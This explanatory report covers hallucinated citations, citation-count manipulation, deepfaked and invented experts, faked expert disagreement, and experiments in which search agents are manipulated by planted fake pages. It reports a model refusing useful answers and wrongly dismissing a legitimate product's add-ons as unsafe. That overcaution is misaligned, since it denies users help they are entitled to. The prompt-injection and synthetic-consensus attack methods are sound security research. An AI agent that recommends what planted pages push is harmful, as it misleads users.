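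In court, a false citation can make nonexistent law look real. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a public tracker had counted 1,598 US cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed a penalty of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. The tracker can include only cases that somebody noticed, but opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check citations, unlike most readers of a journal article.

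### Carelessness and deceit

Most invented references in papers look like accidents. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and Zhao and colleagues also found them thinly scattered among real ones. In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of real PubMed numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the references could not be found in public databases.

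Someone who wants to deceive has little reason to invent a source, because a quick search can expose it. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim is safer. Still, some cases of invented references are hard to explain as a single careless slip. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team could check were invented. The invented references all closely matched the paper's topic and carried the names of real urologists. Even so, the references alone can't show whether the authors knew they were fake.

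Even a fake reference included by accident is evidence about the rest of a paper, because it shows that nobody checked that reference. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, although the moderators do not routinely check reference lists.

Models may invent references by accident less often as they improve. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study found the newest models hardly ever invent references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialized academic search tools and found that almost none were invented, because these tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation.

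Many people use weaker tools, though. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that free and cheap models are probably not improving on legal questions. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and found more invalid references when the citation instructions were stricter. Even if a model invents only one reference in a hundred, about 40% of unchecked lists of fifty references will contain at least one fake.

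### How publishers responded

In May 2026 arXiv clarified its penalty for authors who submit a paper with clear evidence of unchecked LLM output, such as invented references. According to Research Information, they face a one-year ban, after which arXiv will post their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references had been getting past arXiv's moderators.

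Conferences disagreed about how much a single fake reference should count against a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found invented references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Software flagged suspicious references, people confirmed that the sources did not exist, and ACL announced it would reject the papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was more lenient after an outside analysis found at least 53 affected papers from 2025. Its board held that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research. Jessica (2026) mocks that position in *machine learning research is not serious research and therefore hallucinated references are…*.

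An invented reference does more damage in a review article, which consists mainly of other people's findings, than in an experimental paper, where the new data may be sound even if the introduction cites a source that does not exist. Topaz's team found that reviews also had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers.

Journals have been slow to correct fake references they have already published. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) describes an exception, with Taylor & Francis retracting the editorial after the editors could not explain its fake references. Peer review doesn't catch many fakes before publication. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references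 remained in the published versions.

A fake reference that stays in print also becomes harder to recognize. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a search for an invented title may turn up an entry. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had increased steeply since 2024. They accepted a title as real if several papers cited it consistently, so they would have missed any fake that enough authors had copied.

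### Whether the source supports the claim

AI assistants now attach citations to many of their answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how these citations affect trust. In March 2024, the researchers had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. All the answers came from ChatGPT, cut to three sentences if necessary. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The links led either to relevant search results or to random pages found for other participants' questions.

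Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came from the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. Given the number of answers in each group, the 0.13-point increase has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, which would be wider after allowing for each person having rated ten answers. The experiment shows more clearly that people trust answers more when they include relevant links, and that people seldom check those links.

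"Checking" here meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Participants did this for about one in ten answers (193 of 1,976). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but perhaps they checked because they already had doubts. When participants checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address did not noticeably reduce trust in the chatbot's later answers.

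Readers who did follow the links would often be disappointed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with answers to 1,000 prompts that the researchers ran. They split the answers into single claims and used LLMs to judge whether the web pages supported each one. Human annotators agreed with these judgments 93% of the time.

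The citations directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the system and setting. Some of the other claims had support from a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or retrieved but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the system had retrieved. The 30–46% figure probably counts claims with no link directly after them as unsupported, so it doesn't mean that more than half of all citations were wrong. Unsupported claims were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported.

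Only 1–2% of the links in these answers were invented, so a program that checks whether sources exist would pass nearly all of them and miss the more common problem of real sources cited incorrectly. People also miscite real sources. CIDRAP notes that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error.

### Citation counts and the h-index

A citation count is a form of social proof, in which each citing paper counts as an endorsement. Universities and funders also use citation counts to judge researchers, often through the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each.

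Suppose a researcher has ten papers and plants six fake documents online, each citing all ten:

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations before | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Citations after | 18 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Before the six documents are added, the fourth paper has 5 citations and the fifth has 4, so the h-index is 4. Afterward, the eighth paper has 8 citations and the ninth has 7, so the h-index rises to 8. The six documents add 60 citations, but 23 would be enough to reach an h-index of 8 if the researcher gave them only to the papers that needed them. A single citation to the fifth paper would raise the index from 4 to 5.

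In *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) inflated citation counts on real profiles. They wrote six documents under a false name and uploaded them to a personal page on the University of Granada's website, adding 774 citations to 129 papers by members of their research group. The h-indexes of researchers and journals rose.

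They managed this ten years before ChatGPT, so producing convincing text was not the main obstacle. But anyone who looked would have seen that hundreds of citations came from six documents by one unknown author. An LLM makes it easier to spread the same citations across many plausible papers on different subjects, just as an operator spreads one opinion across many personas.

Researchers can also pay for citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for signs of citation fraud and found a service that sells citations. Posing as a fictional author, they bought 50. They also surveyed faculty at highly ranked universities and confirmed that many use Google Scholar to evaluate scientists, which gives researchers a reason to buy citations.

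### Paper mills and the indexes that list their work

Paper mills are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts to researchers who need publications. LLMs reduce the cost of writing these manuscripts, and a mill could also use each one's reference list to cite its customers' work.

Evidence that paper mills are using LLMs is suggestive but limited. Topaz's team found two authors at the core of 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with a paper mill, and that more mill activity may explain part of the rise in fake references.

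Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited nonexistent work had published much less than their peers before 2023 but had caught up by 2025. Paper mills could produce this pattern, but so could inexperienced researchers who write faster with an LLM and don't check the results.

Google Scholar does little to keep such papers out. It collects documents automatically, mostly on technical criteria, and anyone can upload a paper for it to index. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), Haider and colleagues searched the site for phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers whose authors appeared to have used an LLM without saying so. More than half were about health, the environment or computing, and many had spread to several websites. The search would have missed any paper from which these phrases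 had been deleted.

Scopus, Web of Science and the Directory of Open Access Journals are more selective, but they mostly screen whole journals, not each article. The table combines the findings of Haider and colleagues with those of Zhao and colleagues:

| Index or archive | Main screening | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Automated, mostly technical | Listed all 139 suspect papers |
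| Selective journal indexes | Choice of journals | 19 of the 139 were in journals they list |
| PubMed Central | Journals' own peer review | 0.27% of references invented |
| arXiv | Moderators, without routine reference checks | 0.39% invented |
| bioRxiv | No peer review | 0.21% invented |
| SSRN | No peer review | 1.91% invented |

The 19 papers do not give a failure rate for selective indexes, because nobody knows how many fakes those journals received or rejected. Differences between fields may explain some of the gaps between archives. Still, the peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central did no better than bioRxiv's preprints. A journal's prestige was also a weak guide. Invented references were clearly rarer in the most influential tenth of journals and more common in the least influential tenth, but the rate showed no consistent pattern in between.

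Counting only citations from selected journals would have excluded the six documents on the Granada website. It would be less effective against a paper mill that can publish in one of those journals.

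## Fabricated experts and false expert agreement

Most readers learn what experts think from a doctor in a video, a specialist in a news story, or a statement about what most scientists believe, rather than from reference lists. A faker can attribute false statements to a real expert, invent an expert, or misrepresent how far a profession agrees. AI has made the first two much easier. Misrepresenting agreement needs no AI, and it is the only one of the three whose effect on readers researchers have measured well.

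### Real doctors, false endorsements

In August 2025, a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask if he knew he was on TikTok. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) reports that someone had altered footage of a real conference talk so that he appeared to discuss "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which women stick one leg out of bed to cool down. Taylor-Robinson is not a menopause specialist. The fake also recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company, with a link in the account's profile.

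The university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that they broke no rules. After Taylor-Robinson and his children complained, TikTok restricted the videos' visibility but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, contacted it on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's email. TikTok blamed a moderation error. By then the "thermometer leg" video had more than 365,000 views and 2,878 bookmarks.

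The same account had posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England. Full Fact also found fakes of specialists at Stanford and Harvard on TikTok, and apparent fakes of other well-known people on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Google labeled the YouTube videos as altered or synthetic. Meta said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact saw no action against the posts it had flagged. X did not reply.

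Nobody has shown who made the videos. Wellness Nest pays people who bring customers to its website, and some of the links looked like commission links. The company said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it and did not answer when asked if the links had produced any sales. A commission scheme can reward fakers even if the company knows nothing about them. Full Fact found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest with deepfakes.

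An impersonated expert can complain, as Taylor-Robinson did, but a wholly synthetic doctor has no real counterpart who could. Science Feedback reports that in January 2026 the news outlet Indicator found dozens of accounts posting videos of synthetic doctors, mostly on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. Some sold health products or e-books. Fakers can also add the name of a real institution. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes a video with a prominent Mayo Clinic logo above a sign that read "Mayo Cliniric Medical".

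### Do AI-made endorsements work?

Video and view counts do not show how many people believed a fake doctor or bought anything. A direct test would compare the beliefs or purchases of people shown a genuine endorsement with those of people shown an AI-made one. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The closest experiment, *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), used a health lesson instead of an advertisement. The researchers filmed an actor giving a seven-minute talk about viruses, then used software available in 2023 to make versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. They analyzed data from 365 Americans, who each watched one version and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was from 1 to 7.

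The real recording scored 6.18 for credibility and the fully synthetic one 5.64, both well above the midpoint of 4. Replacing only the face or only the voice made no significant difference. Quizzes before and after viewing showed that viewers of every version learned about the same amount.

Visible flaws probably explain much of the drop. Of the people who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% thought it was digitally altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the real recording. People who suspected alteration gave lower ratings. In another of the team's experiments, adding a ghosting effect to a real video, without any AI, lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. Newer tools leave fewer flaws, so the drop may be smaller now.

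The results are also discouraging for real experts, since only 47% of viewers of the untouched recording said it was unaltered, though the question itself may have made some of them suspicious. Wegmann and colleagues deliberately used an unknown presenter who was selling nothing, so their experiment cannot show how much a trusted doctor's face adds to an advertisement.

### Experts who do not exist

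Invented experts have also appeared in newspapers. *Named* (Waugh, 2026), an investigation for the British journalism trade publication Press Gazette, lists more than 50 experts who apparently do not exist. Together they had appeared more than 1,000 times in the British press. One, Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychiatrist working for a sex toy shop, appeared dozens of times. MyJobQuote, a site for finding tradespeople, and two related companies supplied more than 20 others, who commented on subjects from interior design to gardening.

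The companies mainly want better search rankings. Search engines give weight to links from newspapers, so a public relations firm sends reporters free expert comment in the hope of a link to its client. AI can produce the comment and a portrait of the person who supposedly made it. Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with sources, told Waugh that it rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were authentic.

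Waugh and Ponsford (2026) examined 50 articles from each of five British newspapers for *Faces of fakery*, to see how often fake experts are quoted. In 24 of the 250 articles (nearly 10%), the expert did not exist, could not be traced, or was not named. This is not a rate for British journalism as a whole, because the researchers chose newspapers that had published fakes before and searched for phrases common in PR-led stories, such as "expert warns".

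The rate also depends on the definition. NeoMam, the PR agency that helped with the research, puts the share of "untraceable" experts at 33%, because it also counts people who exist but show no sign of the expertise they claim. It reports a share of 46% in home and gardening stories and 15% in finance. This may be partly because anyone can claim to be a gardening expert, whereas many financial advisers appear on a professional register.

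Some cases are hard to classify. The company Global Work and Travel admitted that Jessie Chambers, its widely quoted travel writer, was not a real person, but described her as a "representative voice" for its staff. Press Gazette removed a dating site's relationship expert from its list after the site said her advice drew on 14 years in the industry. Other sources were real people commenting far outside their field, such as a carpet company's e-commerce specialist who gave advice on pest control.

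The Sun deleted five of the articles Waugh and Ponsford had flagged. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has compiled a directory of trusted PR agencies, although it says some previously trusted agencies have also sent it fake quotes.

A publisher can invent an expert without a PR firm. EFF, an American digital rights group, found that the site News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members within two months. Such quotations use a real organization's reputation, much like the Mayo Clinic sign.

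### How a quotation becomes a credential

Readers treat a newspaper quotation as evidence that an expert is real because they assume the reporter checked. If a careful reporter accepts every real expert and one fake in ten, being quoted has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the expert being real. If a second reporter checks independently and just as carefully, the two quotations have a combined ratio of 100.

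A reporter in a hurry may instead search for the name, find the first article and take it as proof that the expert is real. The second quotation then adds no evidence, and the ratio stays at 10. If the first reporter didn't check either, the ratio is 1. A name that has appeared in thirty articles looks as though thirty reporters have vetted it, even if none has. The first decision matters most, as in an informational cascade, so a fake expert who gets into one newspaper should find it easier to get into the next.

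NeoMam's managing director, Alex Cassidy, told Waugh and Ponsford that unrealistic deadlines discourage journalists from checking whether an expert is real. The quotations can also stay online after they are exposed. Press Gazette identified more than 500 stories based on MyJobQuote's press releases, and publishers have deleted many of them, but far from all. The rest remain available to other reporters and to AI systems that search the web for authorities.

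### Why agreement among experts persuades

Expert agreement persuades people through a credibility heuristic, which *The gateway belief model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) sums up as "consensus implies correctness". As with any other crowd, experts' agreement is reliable only to the extent that they reached their views separately.

Most of the research concerns the true message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The public tends to underestimate this figure. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found that its 10,527 participants guessed 12 percentage points too low on average.

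According to the gateway belief model, correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement leads to smaller changes in their other views. They become more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and worry about it more, which then increases their support for action. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Consensus messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with a control group.

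They also estimated how much a one-point change at each stage changes the next. Multiplying the estimates along the chain gives the effect that the model implies for each outcome, with everything on a 100-point scale:

| Outcome | Calculation | Implied change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | Estimated directly | 12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.5 |
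| Belief that humans cause it | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Support for public action | 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 | 0.5 |

A change of nearly 13 points in what people think scientists believe therefore becomes half a point of support for action.

Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, argued that the data did not show even that much. People who saw a message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action, and Kahan thought a badly specified statistical model had obscured this. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that an indirect effect can exist when the total effect is too small to detect, and that the original experiment's unequal group sizes made it less sensitive. In their 2019 replication with 6,301 Americans, the message did have a direct effect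 on support for action.

Later studies found that the effect shrinks along the chain. The table gives results from the 27-country test and from *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Both express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | 27-country test | 43 experiments combined |
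|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.12 (all scientific facts tested) |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | – |
| Worry | 0.05 | – |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | – |

An effect of 0.47 means the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who didn't. For support for action, the figure is 51%, and 50% would mean no effect.

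*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) did find a significant effect on support for action across nine studies with 12,975 participants. A large enough sample can make even a tiny effect statistically significant, so this conflicts less with the 27-country test than it seems to. Seven of the nine studies came from the United States. In *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?*, Tschötschel describes the effects in Germany as almost negligible, mainly because most Germans already accept the science.

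Some of the effect on estimated agreement could come from people repeating the 97% they have just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tests this by assuming that every answer at or near 97% is repetition. Even then, the message made estimates more accurate than the control group's. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were only repeating the number.

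Evidence about behavior is more limited. A 2026 test of the most-cited climate messages found no effect on actual donations, and one of its consensus messages backfired, according to *Climate Change Communication and Misinformation*, a set of research notes.

### The Oregon Petition

If expert agreement persuades people, faking disagreement among experts may dissuade them. Campaigners against climate policy tried this long before generative AI. The organizers of the Oregon Petition say that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed its statement that no scientific evidence shows carbon dioxide emissions will catastrophically heat the atmosphere. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Fewer than 1% of the signatories, or about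 300 people at most, had a background in climate or atmospheric science.

The petition would mislead even if every signature were genuine. It presents people with little special knowledge of the climate as the relevant experts, and it leaves out everyone who would have refused to sign.

Van der Linden and colleagues first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about six common climate myths. The claim that scientists do not agree, which they based on the petition, was both the most familiar and the most persuasive. They then recruited 2,167 people online and asked them to estimate the level of scientific agreement before and after reading different material:

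| Material | Change in estimated agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A neutral word puzzle | +0.4 |
| The 97% message | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The 97% message, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% message, a general and a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

Reading the petition after the 97% message eliminated the message's average effect. Among Republicans, the combination lowered estimates by 8 points, nearly as much as the petition alone did, though this result comes from a fairly small group.

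The general warning was that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided, and it preserved about a third of the message's effect. The detailed warning, which added facts about the petition's signatories, preserved about two thirds. A detailed warning works only if its writer knows in advance which fake the readers will see, whereas a general one could cover fakes that do not exist yet.

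Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same experiment in *The gateway (mis)belief model* to check whether the petition also changed people's own views. They compared 392 people who had read only the petition with 363 who had done the puzzle. With answers converted to a 100-point scale, the petition's readers were about 3 points less convinced that climate change was happening and that humans caused it, 2.5 points less worried, and 3 points less supportive of action.

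These drops are larger than the half-point gain in support that the 2015 study implies for a true message, but the samples and questions differed too much to conclude that false dissent has the larger effect. The petition also makes a claim about the climate itself, so readers may have responded to both that claim and the signatures. In the reanalysis, only about a third of the petition's effect on support for action came through perceived agreement and the related beliefs, and the rest was direct.

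Logemann and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and their participants leaned liberal. In a smaller experiment that they also reanalyzed, participants had seen the 97% message a week earlier. The petition still lowered estimated agreement by about 7 points but had no significant effect on worry or support for action. With only 207 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

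A single false number can also make experts seem divided. Tschötschel describes a 2026 experiment by Jan-Pascal Göbel and colleagues, who told some of their 943 German participants that only 55% of scientists agreed about climate change. The false figure lowered these participants' estimates of scientific agreement, which rose again after they received correct information.

Göbel's team needed one sentence and no scientists to make its claim, so AI would do little to make such claims easier to produce, but it could make them harder to check. Anyone who read the Oregon Petition's list could notice Charles Darwin, but an AI-generated list could give every invented signatory a plausible name, a portrait, a specialty and a set of publications. Nobody seems to have tested whether this detail would persuade more readers. If readers look up signatories as rarely as they check a chatbot's citations,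 the added detail would matter less for them than for the journalists and fact-checkers who might otherwise have exposed the list.

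## AI assistants that rely on the same cues

Many people now ask a search agent, an AI system that searches the web and turns what it finds into an answer or recommendation. The agent weighs reviews, credentials and citations for them, and it can misjudge these cues much as people do. A faker may therefore no longer need to convince readers directly.

### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a good payroll service for a small firm. The assistant sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results. Each result has a web address, a title, a short summary and usually the text of the page. After reading the results, the assistant either searches again or writes its answer.

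Cues can affect the agent's answer at several points. The search engine's ranking determines which pages the agent sees. A page's address, title and author credentials suggest how much authority it has. Several pages that recommend the same service look like agreement, and a page that cites another seems to confirm it. This basic process does not check whether the pages have different owners.

The user then sees one confidently worded answer, perhaps with a few links. An ordinary list of search results can reveal an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable outlet among them. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that an assistant's answer hides this warning sign. Users could still open the links, but Ding and colleagues found that they seldom check citations. If a popular assistant relies on a fake page, the mistake can also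 affect everyone who asks it a similar question, rather than a single shopper.

### Testing agents with planted pages

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues introduced a test called SearchGEO. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they picked a product or service that an imaginary attacker wanted the model to recommend, and used an LLM to write fake pages promoting it. They inserted these pages into saved lists of real Google results, so nothing false went online. Each model answered every question seven times, once with clean results and six times with different kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model.

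Three of the manipulations used cues that also persuade people. In forged authority, one page appeared to come from a respected institution. In synthetic consensus, three pages that appeared to come from an institution, a news outlet and a forum separately supported the product. The third manipulation combined forged authority with a citation chain, in which a review cited the authoritative-looking page and a forum post cited both. For seven of the models, the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of manipulated cases in which the model recommended what the attacker wanted.

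| Model | All six manipulations | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Authority and citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
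| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The first column understates how well fake social proof works because it includes three manipulations that nearly always failed. These relied on text that human visitors would not see or on a search summary that did not match its page. On Gemini 3 Flash, the three manipulations based on authority and agreement succeeded about 55% of the time.

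Hidden text failed most often when it gave the model an instruction. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions worked in 2.3% of cases, while hidden statements presented as facts worked in 18.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognize and refuse suspicious instructions. Fake evidence contains no instructions, so the model has nothing to refuse and reaches the attacker's conclusion by itself.

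To find out what made agreement persuasive, the researchers varied the number of fake pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page made almost no difference, and neither did moving the fakes up or down the list. The second page roughly doubled the odds of success, and the third multiplied them by about 2.7. Likelihood ratios from independent sources multiply in a similar way, although the share of successful attacks doesn't directly measure the model's confidence. The model seems to discount obvious copies but not different pages from one operator. People responded similarly to repeated posts in experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues.

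A failed attack can still influence an answer. Chen and colleagues had an LLM score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved toward the attacker's goal. Among failed attacks that used a citation chain, 15% moved the answer by at least 0.3. After such an attack, a user might see a fake product listed as worth considering, though not as the first choice.

The success rates apply only when the attacker has already got the fake pages into the search results, so they don't measure how often real users receive a corrupted answer. Each manipulation was tried on only 44 questions, so one success changes a rate by 2.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fail in any of the 264 manipulated cases, but its true failure rate could still be about 1%. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the fake pages and judged the answers, though a model from another company agreed with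 its judgments on a sample.

Cheaper models often did worse than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in one in eight cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never failed. DeepSeek's cheaper Flash model failed about twice as often as its Pro model. Chen and colleagues warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers", because people who use a cheaper assistant cannot tell that it is easier to manipulate.

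Developers have since replaced most of these models, and nobody seems to have published the same test on their successors. The study gives only limited reason to expect newer models to resist these attacks better. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an attack success rate of 25.8%, and the citation chain worked on it more often than on the older Gemini 3 Flash (75.0% against 65.9%).

### Too little suspicion and too much

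A developer can tell a model to be careful. Chen and colleagues prompted three models to scrutinize sources, compare them with one another and look for signs of manipulation. Attack success fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Comparing sources probably has limited use against synthetic consensus, because some of the other sources are fakes that support the same claim.

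The software around a model also affects how often these attacks succeed. The researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with nearly its default settings. This lowered attack success for DeepSeek and MiniMax, but on Gemini 3 Flash it raised the success rate of forged authority from 27% to 59%. A defense that works for one model may therefore make another more vulnerable.

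Models can also be too suspicious. In a smaller test, the researchers asked models which "skill" to install in OpenClaw for each of ten tasks, such as booking travel or running payroll. Skills are add-ons that let an agent do new kinds of tasks, so a bad recommendation could lead someone to install malicious software. Even when all the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a useful answer, and in eight of the ten cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three fake pages promoted a skill that didn't exist, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it.

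Claude's excessive suspicion seems to have been specific to OpenClaw. In a further check, it did not wrongly reject any of eight ordinary developer tools. It also stopped dismissing OpenClaw when the task was only to read information, such as tracking flight prices instead of booking flights, though it still seldom gave a useful answer. Some caution about software that can spend money is reasonable. But if many fakes appear in a new product category, an assistant that responds by distrusting the whole category will also harm the honest sellers in it.

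GPT-5.4-mini's results here contrast with the main test, where it resisted nearly every attack. Chen and colleagues noticed that it searched only about 1.4 times per case, and suggest that GPT models rely more on what they learned in training. That would protect a model when it already knows the leading products, but not when a product is too new to appear in its training data. The larger GPT-5.5 did little better, accepting 16 of 18 fake skills across three agent systems. Success on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge unfamiliar sources.

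### A test that found no clear effect of extra publishers

In November 2026, Boots reported a result that seems to conflict with SearchGEO. An AI agent had to prepare a short brief about a fictional event or a supply of equipment, using three reports that all relied on one unsupported claim. The agent wrongly treated the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%) when the reports came from a single publisher and in 47 of 60 (78.3%) when they came from several. This difference is too small to support the idea that more publishers make a claim more convincing.

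The test had limited room to show an effect. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a model far smaller than those behind leading assistants, and it accepted every false claim in the event briefs under both conditions. Only the error rate for equipment briefs could rise, and it went from 50.0% to 56.7%. The errors were not random, because the model handled all 60 cases correctly when independent records supported a true claim.

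Another difference is that SearchGEO increased the number of fake pages, while Boots always supplied three reports and changed only how many publishers' names appeared on them. The reports in Boots also showed where their information came from, so the agent could have noticed that they shared a source, whereas SearchGEO's fake pages posed as unrelated. Additional pages may therefore persuade a model while additional names on the same number of pages do not. SearchGEO is the better guide to how commercial assistants respond to hidden coordination, but its evidence about the number of sources comes from one of the most easily manipulated models it tested.

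### Prestige, dates and matching words

A genuine paper's prestige can also affect what an assistant recommends. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 research questions in computer science, each with ten papers to choose from. The models saw each paper's title and abstract, along with its journal or conference, citation count, and authors' h-indexes and institutions. When the researchers swapped these signs of prestige between high-ranking and low-ranking papers without changing the titles or abstracts, the recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases.

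Some of those changes may have been chance, because the models ran on default settings, which can give different answers to the same question. The shift in which papers they recommended is stronger evidence. Top-ranked papers made up 30% of the options and received 52.1% of recommendations with their real details, but 32.5% after the swap. The share going to low-ranked papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Inflating the details of a single middling paper had a weaker effect. The models chose such papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance.

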